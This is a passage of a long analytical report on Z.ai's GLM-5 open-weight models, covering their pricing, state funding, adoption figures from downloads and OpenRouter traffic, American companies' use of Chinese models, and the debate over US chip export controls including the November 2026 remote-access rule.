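The price rises then stopped, at least for a while. The API price stayed the same for GLM-5.2, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The cheapest coding plan, which had risen from $27 a quarter with GLM-5 to $48.60 with GLM-5.1, fell to $12.60 a month, or $37.80 a quarter, with GLM-5.2, though the way customers are billed may account for part of the drop. Z.ai kept the previous model's price when it opened the GLM-5.4 API on 2 December, as IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026) reported.

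Z.ai raised prices in the months when it was short of computing power and turning away new customers, as most businesses would. A company that had made its customers dependent and begun to exploit them would probably keep raising prices. Z.ai's power to overcharge was also limited, because the MIT licence allowed any other host to sell GLM-5.1 for less, and customers could change suppliers without changing models.

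In their own case studies, the House committees examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees found that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one, so even if the two companies depend on Chinese models, no one in China has yet charged them for it.

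Z.ai lost roughly 12 yuan for every yuan of sales in the first half of 2025, though sales grew fast in the second half. Large losses like these are not in themselves evidence of a government plan, since OpenAI has also lost billions of dollars a year while building its business.

The state has helped pay for them, however. In March 2025 alone, investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into Z.ai, almost six times its revenue for the previous year. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*, the State Council's opinions give state capital a prominent role in funding AI, alongside long-term private money. In early November 2026, the state-owned phone company China Mobile signed a cooperation agreement with Z.ai, according to a Yicai headline.

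Buying shares differs from giving a subsidy because the investor expects to make money. The cities that invested in March 2025 probably did very well, given how far Z.ai's market value had risen by August 2026. But they took a risk on a company with little revenue and very large losses, and local governments in China often invest as much to attract an industry as to earn a return. Without public money, Z.ai might have had to charge more or release less.

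On balance, commercial motives explain more of what Z.ai has done, including the timing of its price rises and the condition in the GLM-5.3 licence, which applies to Chinese and foreign companies alike. The committees are right that public money and policy make it easier to give models away. Their comparison with Huawei is less convincing for models that companies have already downloaded. A carrier needed Huawei's spare parts and updates, while a company with a copy of GLM-5.2 can keep running it without anything more from Z.ai.

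A company that has built its products around GLM still needs Z.ai for the next version. Models go out of date within months, and the next one could be closed, cost more or come with conditions the company cannot accept. The committees' worry is strongest here, and the 2026 changes at Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba give it some support.

### Would Beijing let the releases continue?

The Chinese government has considered restricting the models that its own policy promotes. Reuters reported on 7 July 2026, citing three people familiar with the talks, that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June to discuss limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. According to Knobloch's *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models*, two of these people said the talks covered both open and closed models. The talks also covered models that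 the companies had not yet released.

Quartz (2026) stresses that the talks had no timeline and might lead to nothing. One idea was to treat the theft or unauthorised disclosure of private AI technology as a national security offence. That would not affect a company that chose to publish its weights.

The House committees cite these talks as a sign that access could become costly. A simpler possible explanation is that Beijing had started to see its best models as too valuable or too dangerous to share, much as Washington had when it cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models that June. Restricting access would be an odd way to build dependence, because foreign companies that expect a cut-off have good reason to choose another supplier.

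Beijing did not stop the next releases. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 seven weeks after the Reuters report, and Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. GLM-5.4 is harder to interpret. Z.ai launched it on 23 November but held back the weights and the API for safety work, according to Willison and Yicai. It opened the API nine days later. On 3 December the National Supercomputing Internet, a state-backed platform, also began offering GLM-5.4, including in a discounted subscription, according to China Science Daily's *智谱GLM-5.4上线国家超算互联网* (2026). By then businesses could pay to use the model through at least two services, but the weights were still private and Z.ai had not said which licence they would carry.

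## Who uses GLM-5 and other Chinese open models?

The known users of GLM-5 and its successors are mainly programmers, and most of them probably reach the models through a paid service. Some companies have built Chinese open models into their products, but the documented cases mostly involve Alibaba's Qwen models or Moonshot's Kimi. Qwen leads in downloads, and DeepSeek leads in the traffic that outsiders can measure. Nobody has a full count of the users of any of these models, because companies can run them on their own servers without telling anyone.

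### Ways to use the model

Z.ai sells GLM models itself, through its API and coding subscription. Subscribers sometimes get a new model a few days before Z.ai publishes the weights, as they did with GLM-5.2.

The MIT licence allows other companies to host the models. Amazon (through Bedrock), Google (through Vertex AI), Cerebras and Together AI have all offered GLM models. Their customers' text does not go to Z.ai, but OpenRouter users need to check which host receives their requests.

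A company can also run the weights on its own machines, or buy a product that contains a derivative model without knowing where the model came from. In October 2025 the American company Cognition released a coding model, SWE-1.5, and said only that it had started from a leading open-source model. Many developers suspected that this was GLM-4.6, Z.ai's flagship at the time, but Cognition did not confirm it.

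### What it takes to run GLM-5

The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each:

744 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1,490 gigabytes

744 billion × 1 byte ≈ 744 gigabytes

A common type of data-centre server has eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes. The one-byte version of GLM-5 fits on one such server and leaves about 380 gigabytes for users' conversations. The two-byte version needs at least 11 chips, so it requires a second server. Z.ai's previous flagship, GLM-4.7, was a 717-gigabyte download, according to Willison's post *GLM-5*, so it fitted on one server without compression.

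The best graphics cards for home computers have 32 gigabytes of memory each, so holding the one-byte version of GLM-5 would take 24 cards. A workstation with 512 gigabytes of memory could hold a four-bit version, which takes up about 370 gigabytes, but the model would generate text slowly and might make more mistakes.

Renting a server to run GLM-5 saves money only for heavy users. If each chip costs $3 an hour, running eight all month costs about $17,500. At GLM-5's launch prices, with three tokens of input for every token of output, the same money would buy about 11 billion tokens from Z.ai. A company that uses fewer would spend less on the API, though it may have other reasons to keep its data in-house.

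Anyone can download GLM-5, but in practice only those with a data-centre machine or a hosting provider can use it. In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla, 27 per cent named high computing costs as a challenge with open models in general, and 23 per cent named the complexity of deployment. Mozilla also found that the best model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the overall leader on Artificial Analysis' index, while the best one that fits on a single server scored 10 points below.

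### What GLM-5 cost at launch

GLM-5 was much cheaper per token than the American models Z.ai compared it with. The last column shows the price of a job with three million input tokens and one million output tokens.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | $1.00 | $3.20 | $6.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (shorter inputs) | $2.00 | $12.00 | $18.00 |
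| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14.00 | $19.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $40.00 |

GLM-5 cost about a third as much as Google's and OpenAI's models in this example, and less than a sixth as much as Anthropic's. These figures are based on list prices and the same number of tokens for every model. A model that needs twice as many tokens to finish a job loses half of its price advantage, and a failed attempt adds the cost of a retry or of a person's time.

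Z.ai kept a large price advantage into the summer. In July, AsiaOne's *A new, inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that GLM-5.2 cost roughly a sixth as much to operate as closed American frontier models. Other Chinese models lost some of their price advantage. DeepSeek more than doubled its output prices in August, and by September, according to Mozilla's figures, the best open model cost 60 per cent as much as the leading closed model.

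### Downloads and derivative models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the most detailed download figures, covering about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Chinese models took the lead in summer 2025. The totals include automated downloads.

Qwen alone accounted for 942 million downloads, more than four-fifths of the Chinese total. Most were of small models that run on a single chip or even a laptop. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all models from Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Z.ai and Moonshot therefore account for little of China's lead in downloads, although Lambert wrote in June that they had the best reputations among open-model developers.

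GLM-5 did very well for a model of its size. The table gives total downloads at three points after each model's release.

| Model | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 362,000 | 4.4 million | 8.1 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100,000 | 1.4 million | 10.4 million |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 258,000 | 2.2 million | 6.4 million |
| GLM-4.7 | 39,000 | 144,000 | 685,000 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25,000 | 114,000 | 648,000 |

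Lambert and Brand also compare each model with others in its size class, since small models always get more downloads:

relative adoption = the model's downloads ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its class at the same age

Among models above 250 billion parameters, the tenth-ranked model had about 218,000 downloads after 30 days. GLM-5 had 4.4 million, about 20 times as many. That ratio fell to 7.4 after 90 days, still well ahead of Qwen3.5 397B's but behind Kimi K2.5's. GLM-4.7's never reached 1.

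Hugging Face records a download whenever software requests a model's files, so these figures can't be a count of users. An automated system that fetches the model every time it restarts adds to the total each time. If each of GLM-5's 8.1 million downloads had gone to a separate eight-chip server, those servers would have needed 65 million chips, almost certainly more than existed. The numbers can also jump for no obvious reason. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after three months and 16 million before another three months had passed.

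Download counts also miss a lot of use. A hosting company can download GLM-5 once and serve thousands of customers, and many Chinese developers use ModelScope instead of Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand argue that the broad trends still hold, because other measures of use show the same trends. By 23 May the one-byte version of GLM-5 had 7.9 million downloads, the great majority of the model's total, which suggests that most of those running it had a single server.

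Qwen's lead is even larger among derivative models. In February 2026, 70 per cent of new derivatives published on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models and 69 per cent were based on Qwen, leaving almost none for GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek. Most developers lack the resources to train a 744-billion-parameter model further, but they can adapt a small Qwen model on one chip. These figures cover only published models, and companies that modify a model for their own use rarely publish the result.

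### Traffic through OpenRouter

OpenRouter publishes how many tokens its customers send to and receive from each model, which is a closer measure of actual use. GLM-5 ranked near the top only briefly. According to a headline in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, it had dropped out of the leading group by 2 March, less than three weeks after its release.

GLM-5.2 did better. It came seventh in the last full week of June, with 66 per cent more traffic than the week before, according to *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%* (宋, 2026) in the same paper. The small GLM-5.3-Flash came second in one October week, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), and third in late November, according to *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026). The table compares its usage, in trillions of tokens, with that of DeepSeek's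 models in the leading group.

| Week in 2026 | All traffic | Leading GLM model | Leading DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–28 June | 46.7 | GLM-5.2: 2.1 (4.5%) | 4.7 (10%) |
| 5–11 October | 172 | GLM-5.3-Flash: 12.2 (7%) | 41 (24%) |
| 16–22 November | 210 | GLM-5.3-Flash: 12.2 (6%) | 80.5 (38%) |

Z.ai's traffic grew almost sixfold between June and October but then levelled off, while DeepSeek's kept growing. Most of Z.ai's traffic went to its small model, GLM-5.3-Flash. In early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* showed 12.6 trillion tokens a week for Flash, 3.7 trillion for the full GLM-5.3 and 1.4 trillion for the new GLM-5.4. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 5 trillion.

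Chinese newspapers usually report these rankings as a contest between countries. Among the nine most popular models in the November week, they counted 111 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones. Another 80 trillion tokens went to models outside the top nine, many of them presumably American. In June, American models had 9 per cent of the traffic when 宋 counted only the leading group, but the same article cites a figure of 33 per cent for all models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, down from 72 per cent a year earlier.

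The Chinese lead in November was nevertheless real. Even if every model outside the top nine had been American, the American total would have been about 99 trillion tokens, less than the Chinese 111 trillion. In the week of 7 to 13 September, however, leading Chinese models had 61 trillion of 127 trillion tokens, according to figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), so which country led depended on the models that nobody had assigned to a country.

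Chinese models have a smaller share of spending. Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 per cent of what OpenRouter's customers spent on writing and changing software, the largest category, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), an article from a Chinese state outlet. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10 per cent. Developers seem to use cheap Chinese models for large amounts of simple work and pay more for Claude for hard tasks.

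### Use outside OpenRouter

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimated that OpenRouter's data covered just under 1 per cent of all paid use of language models. The sample is also biased, because people who use a router have usually decided to compare models and switch between them, which makes them more likely than most to try a cheap new one. The data doesn't include a bank's use of models under a contract with OpenAI, or a programmer's use through a subscription to Claude or Z.ai's coding plan.

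A year before Chinese models took the lead, closed models had about 80 per cent of use in the same data, although they cost six times as much on average. These findings come from Nagle and Yue's paper, which Eastwood summarises in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* for MIT's business school. OpenRouter's traffic has grown almost thirtyfold since November 2025, so its customers in late 2026 may be quite different from the ones Nagle and Yue studied.

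Specialised hosting companies handle much more open-model traffic than OpenRouter does. Lambert (2026) reports in *How big is the open model economy today?* that one of them, Fireworks, said in early November that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers with customised models. That is more than 280 trillion a week, which exceeds OpenRouter's total for all models and covers only part of Fireworks' business. The figure does not separate Chinese models from others, and Fireworks has reason to choose a flattering number when announcing its own growth. Amazon and Microsoft probably handle a lot of open-model traffic too, but Lambert has not seen either publish a breakdown by type of model.

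Surveys can capture some of the use that these figures miss. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79 per cent used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production, meaning a finished product or service. Mozilla attributes this to poor tools for running open models, since developers who had given up on them complained mostly about operating them, not about cost. The survey covers open models from every country, so it gives only a rough idea of how many people use Chinese ones.

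### What three American companies told Congress

The best evidence about private-sector use comes from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the three companies that the two House committees questioned in 2026. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what the companies told the committees.

**Airbnb** runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said publicly in October 2025 that Airbnb was "relying a lot" on Qwen. The House committees investigating the company gave his remark as their main reason for concern, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

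DoorDash downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers and put 25 Chinese model families into use. The count of 25 includes only families that cost at least $5,000 each to run, so the total may be higher. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model, which is part of a larger system, could take six months, but it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Customers found out only when an independent developer identified the base model. Cursor is one of the most popular coding tools in the United States, so many American programmers had been using a model derived from a Chinese one without knowing it. The committees' chairmen have proposed a list of components that would show buyers which models a product contains.

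Airbnb and Anysphere used models from Alibaba and Moonshot, not Z.ai. DoorDash's 25 model families could well include GLM. Three companies are too few to show how common the use of Chinese models is, and the committees chose at least Airbnb because it was already known to use one. But the cases show why publicly available figures understate this use. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the developers nothing, and their daily requests never left servers that they or their suppliers controlled.

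The public record on GLM itself in the United States consists mostly of praise from individuals. According to AsiaOne, Snowflake's chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, and the investor Marc Andreessen both spoke highly of GLM-5.2, but this does not show that they adopted it. Start-ups and smaller firms were moving faster than large corporations, which usually need several months to change their AI systems. Banks and security companies were among the most reluctant because they worried about data.

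### Outside the United States and China

Chinese models gained users most quickly in developing countries and in countries with close ties to Beijing. AsiaOne reports that RAND studied website visits from 135 countries and found that the Chinese share of language-model use rose from 3 to 13 per cent in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Microsoft's researchers estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions, and that DeepSeek had more than 40 per cent of the market in Russia.

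Both estimates mainly reflect people using DeepSeek's free chat service, which runs on the company's own servers. They are weak evidence of who downloads open weights, and they don't cover GLM-5, which came out later.

AI Singapore, a national research programme, is a clearer example of a government-backed project that uses the weights. It develops the Sea-Lion models for South-East Asian languages. It built earlier versions on models from Meta and Google, but in November 2025 it released one based on Qwen. The Qwen model has 32 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of GLM-5's total, and a compressed version can run on a good laptop. This probably matters more to the project than slightly higher scores on a coding test, because it wants schools and small businesses to use its model.

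Z.ai has been looking for government customers abroad since before GLM-5. In June 2025, OpenAI wrote that Z.ai was offering AI systems to governments and state-owned companies in Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kenya, and that it ran joint innovation centres in countries such as Indonesia and Vietnam. The systems were meant to run on the customer's own hardware so that governments could keep their data in the country. OpenAI competes directly with Z.ai and had an interest in presenting this as a threat. The offers may not have led to contracts, and it is unclear whether any of these customers has since moved to GLM-5.

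European companies were more hesitant. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Reuters she had seen some discuss whether they could use GLM-5.2, but that clients and partners in Europe and the United States might refuse Chinese models whatever their price or performance. The American order that took Anthropic's strongest models offline in June gave foreign companies a reason to reconsider Chinese models. Brian Tse, head of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, said developers abroad were increasingly aware of the risk of relying only on American services. In Mozilla's survey, Western Europe and South America were the only regions where more developers used closed models than open ones. Security and compliance seem unlikely to be the main reason in Western Europe, where 20 per cent of developers named them as a challenge with open models, compared with 27 per cent in North America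 and 39 per cent in South Asia.

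## Did GLM-5 show that export controls fail?

GLM-5 showed that American export controls had not stopped Z.ai, a company on the Entity List, from building a model close to the best American ones. It is much weaker evidence that the controls had no effect, since nobody knows how good the model would have been if Z.ai could have bought all the chips it wanted. The controls also had a large gap, because Chinese companies could legally rent American chips in other countries. The Commerce Department restricted this only in November 2026, nine months after GLM-5's release.

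### The rules when Z.ai built GLM-5

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the aim as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies could use for frontier models, both military and civilian.

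The bureau then changed course several times. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025, under President Trump, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, this left an opening for suppliers to ship advanced chips to Chinese companies' operations outside China. The department closed the opening with new guidance about a year later. It is unclear how many chips suppliers shipped before then. Z.ai probably did most of GLM-5's training during that year.

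Renting chips was a separate, older gap in the controls. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's briefing, traces it to January 2009, when the bureau decided that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, a view it confirmed in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a company in Beijing that was not allowed to buy them itself. Z.ai's place on the Entity List generally did not prevent it from renting either.

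The bureau also loosened its limits on direct sales four weeks before GLM-5 came out. Under a rule published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026), it would review exports to China case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. It kept a presumption of refusal for the same chips if they went through a third country. The looser rule came too late to have helped much with GLM-5's training.

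### The case that the controls failed

Thirteen months after the Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List, the company released GLM-5, which roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5 on many standard tests. By August, GLM-5.3 was within three points of the leading American model on one broad index. If the controls were meant to keep companies like Z.ai away from the frontier, they did not.

Critics also argue that the controls push China to build its own chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made this argument in May 2025, when he called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 per cent to 50 per cent. A Chinese developer that cannot rely on Nvidia has to spend money and engineering time adapting its software to Huawei's chips, and other developers can reuse much of that work. GLM-5 fits this account quite well, since Z.ai's engineers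 wrote new software for Huawei's Ascend chips and adapted the model to seven Chinese platforms.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the latest restrictions. It suggests that the restrictions may lead Chinese companies to invest more in domestic chips and in training methods that use less energy, which would eventually reduce Nvidia's sales. The consultancy Digital Applied went further in February and treated GLM-5 as proof that a company could train a frontier model without Nvidia.

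Digital Applied's version of the argument assumes that Z.ai trained GLM-5 on Chinese chips, but Z.ai more likely used mainly Nvidia's. Huang's version assumes instead that China would have relied on Nvidia for longer without the controls. The Chinese government had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, seven years before the first restrictions. Even so, private companies had little reason to accept slower chips and immature software while they could buy better ones, so the controls probably sped up the move to Chinese chips. Huang also had an interest in this argument, because his company wanted to sell to China.

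### The case that the controls still worked

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had made the opposing argument in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. He thought well-enforced export controls could stop China from getting millions of chips, but he did not expect them to stop a Chinese company from getting tens of thousands and using them to build a good model. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei had an interest in the answer too.

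On this view, GLM-5 was a poor test of export controls. Its pre-training took about as much computing as 10,000 H100 chips can do in 20 days, perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-5. Z.ai's success with a run of this size is weak evidence that it could manage one ten times larger. Pukar Hamal of SecurityPal AI said in the summer that China lacked the chips for a competitive frontier model.

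Defenders of the controls can also argue that Chinese progress still depended on American hardware. GLM-5 probably did, and the evidence is more direct for Moonshot's Kimi K3. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in that model's development.

Many restricted chips also seem to have reached China itself. SemiAnalysis estimates their total power draw at more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to a summary of its research in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, that is around a million chips, a hundred times the number in the GLM-5 example. Newer chips draw more power, so the true number may be lower.

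Critics can cite that estimate as evidence that the controls failed, since they let through a million chips. Supporters can also use it, arguing that Chinese companies would not have gone to such trouble to get the chips if Huawei's were good enough, and that the remedy is better enforcement. They then have to assume that the United States can close gaps faster than suppliers and buyers find new ones, which it had not managed in the four years to October 2026.

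### Z.ai's shortage of computing power

The most direct evidence that a lack of chips held Z.ai back is that it ran short in February 2026 and restricted new sign-ups. It had just raised more than half a billion dollars on the stock market, so it could have bought more chips if they had been quickly available.

The shortage was in inference, the task Chinese chips are best suited to, and it came just after Z.ai announced that GLM-5 could run on seven kinds of them. The company therefore either could not get enough Chinese chips or could not deploy them fast enough. This counts against the idea that domestic suppliers had already made the controls irrelevant.

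But any company can run short when demand rises suddenly. Anthropic, which has access to the best American chips, put weekly limits on heavy users of its coding tool in August 2025. Installing new servers takes months, even for a company that can buy whatever it likes. Z.ai's shortage also seems to have eased by June, when its prices had stopped rising.

The 23 per cent fall in Z.ai's shares at the time shows very little. A fall of that size from the 20 February price of HK$725 would have left the shares at about HK$558, still far above their launch-day close of HK$402. Investors may just have been correcting a price that had risen too fast.

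### What would count as failure

People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the controls failed, because they judge the controls by different aims. If the aim was to prevent any Chinese company from building a near-frontier model, the controls failed, as GLM-5 and several earlier models show. If the aim was to keep the United States some months ahead, the controls have a better record. Epoch AI estimates that the average gap between open and closed models stayed at three to four months from 2023 to early 2026.

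A steady gap is hard to interpret, though. It could mean that the controls offset what would otherwise have been faster Chinese progress, or that they made no difference and something else kept the gap steady. Distillation complicates this further, because Chinese developers who draw on American models' abilities can undercut the effect of the chip controls (Reuters, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, 2026).

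GLM-5 is good evidence against the strongest claim made for export controls, which is that they can keep China out of the AI race. But it does little to show that the United States would lose nothing by dropping them. The restrictions of November 2026 should be more informative because they affect companies that had come to depend on rented American chips.

### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November the Commerce Department released a 132-page rule on remote access, which took effect three days later without the usual public comment period. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) said they had never seen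 the bureau issue a rule that someone else had written.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", because of a recent presidential order. The chips it covers are ordinary advanced AI chips.

Under the main provision, a supplier of such chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to a company headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The same applies to Macau and to more than 20 other countries under an American arms embargo. If the data centre starts serving Chinese customers on this scale only after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs the licence.

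The bureau will consider applications case by case, which is less strict than a ban or the presumption of refusal it kept in January for chips entering China through third countries. The policy's effect will depend largely on how many licences the bureau grants. Systems that recommend products in online shops or posts on social media are exempt. This exemption could be hard to enforce, since the same chips can also train language models.

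The rule also requires a licence for sending advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau sees a higher than normal risk in these countries that someone will pass the chips on to a forbidden buyer. Companies with American headquarters or parents do not need this licence if the exporter files the required reports, which Stan describes as monthly. The bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

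News reports disagree about when all this starts, mainly because the rule has several dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Deadline for completing shipments that were already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already served Chinese companies need a licence to continue |

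The last date is 90 days after the first. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that this grace period applies to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but the text of the rule applies it to data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before 19 November. A supplier starting new business had no grace period.

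### How much computing is "significant"?

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure the bureau uses to compare different chips. For a single chip, it is the number of trillions of operations per second at peak speed, multiplied by the number of bits in the figures it works with. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,840 units per chip

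12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips

This confirms the figure of roughly 750 H100s in The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). KIberblick's figure of about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s is also correct, because each B200 has about 36,000 units.

A cluster of 758 H100s is too small for pre-training at the pace Chinese companies have kept up. With the estimate of 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations for GLM-5's first training stage, and chips that reach 40 per cent of their peak speed, the calculation is:

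6.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (758 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 22.7 million seconds, or about 260 days

That is nearly nine months, or almost a year at 30 per cent of peak speed. Z.ai released GLM-5 less than seven months after GLM-4.5, its previous generation, and that time also had to cover experiments and later-stage training. A model of 3 trillion parameters, the planned size of GLM-5.5, would take nearly three years with the same amount of text and the same share of active parameters, or less time with a smaller active share.

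A Chinese company might try to rent just under the limit from several data centres, but the rule counts linked data centres as one if they share resources and work as a unified whole. Chips must exchange data constantly during pre-training, so connecting the sites well enough to train a model would probably make them count as one.

Inference is easier to split up. The permitted 758 chips are enough for 94 eight-chip servers, and the limit is the same for the H200, which has the same processing rating as the H100 but more memory. Each server could run its own copy of GLM-5. A company could rent that many servers at several unconnected sites and serve many foreign customers. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to do roughly this, training models inside China and running them abroad.

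The limit would be much tighter if it applied to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, because ten companies, for example, would have to share the 758 chips. The bureau's wording is unclear on this. In some places it describes the computing power that a data centre provides to "an entity", and in others to Chinese "companies" in general. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up data centres to be major subjects of the public comments.

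### The first effects

Moonshot reacted within days by giving up a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. A B300, a Blackwell chip, rented for $7.19 an hour in November, according to one index. At that price, $150 million would pay for about 2,400 chips for a year, several times the threshold. Those chips could pre-train a model of GLM-5's size in about five weeks.

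Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. The company expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to Reuters' original report on the delays, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). KIberblick estimates that Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027.

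The effects on suppliers were broader. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported that Nvidia had told its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. Data centres in Asia have started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rent for a B300 fell 7 per cent from its end-of-October level. American start-ups that rent chips may be among the first to benefit.

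Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is a more doubtful case. Two people told Reuters the company had planned to release it in November. One of them said the company had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new restrictions could delay this until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The rule cannot explain why the model was not ready in November, because it took effect on the 19th, when training was still unfinished, and gave existing data centres another 90 days. The same source attributed the earlier delay to American companies getting better at blocking distillation. There may have been other causes too. A model four times the size of the last one can easily take longer than planned, and Z.ai's engineers were also preparing GLM-5.4, which came out on 23 November.

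Chips had already become harder to get before the rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia was requiring its cloud partners to keep a 51 per cent share for non-Chinese customers. The black-market price of a rack of B300s had reached $2.8 million. Nvidia therefore caused some of the shortage that Chinese developers felt in November, though it may have acted because it expected new rules.

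One anonymous source told Reuters that the rule could further delay GLM-5.5. If that is right, Z.ai was probably counting on rented American chips to finish the model, even though it advertises its independence from them. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* gives the gloomiest forecast for these companies. By early December it was too soon to tell whether it was right, because no Chinese developer had yet released a flagship model that it trained entirely under the new rule, and the deadline for existing data centres was more than two months away.

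### When Washington cut off its own models

Washington has also restricted access to American AI models. In June 2026, a Commerce Department directive made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 the day before Z.ai's subscribers got GLM-5.2. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026), citing CNBC, says Anthropic's interruption lasted two weeks. The company was then allowed to provide its Mythos 5 model to particular federal agencies and companies, but Fable 5 was still unavailable on 1 July. People could still use Anthropic's Opus models, so Kitson's statement that the company had to halt "its activities" is too broad. OpenAI also scaled back the launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

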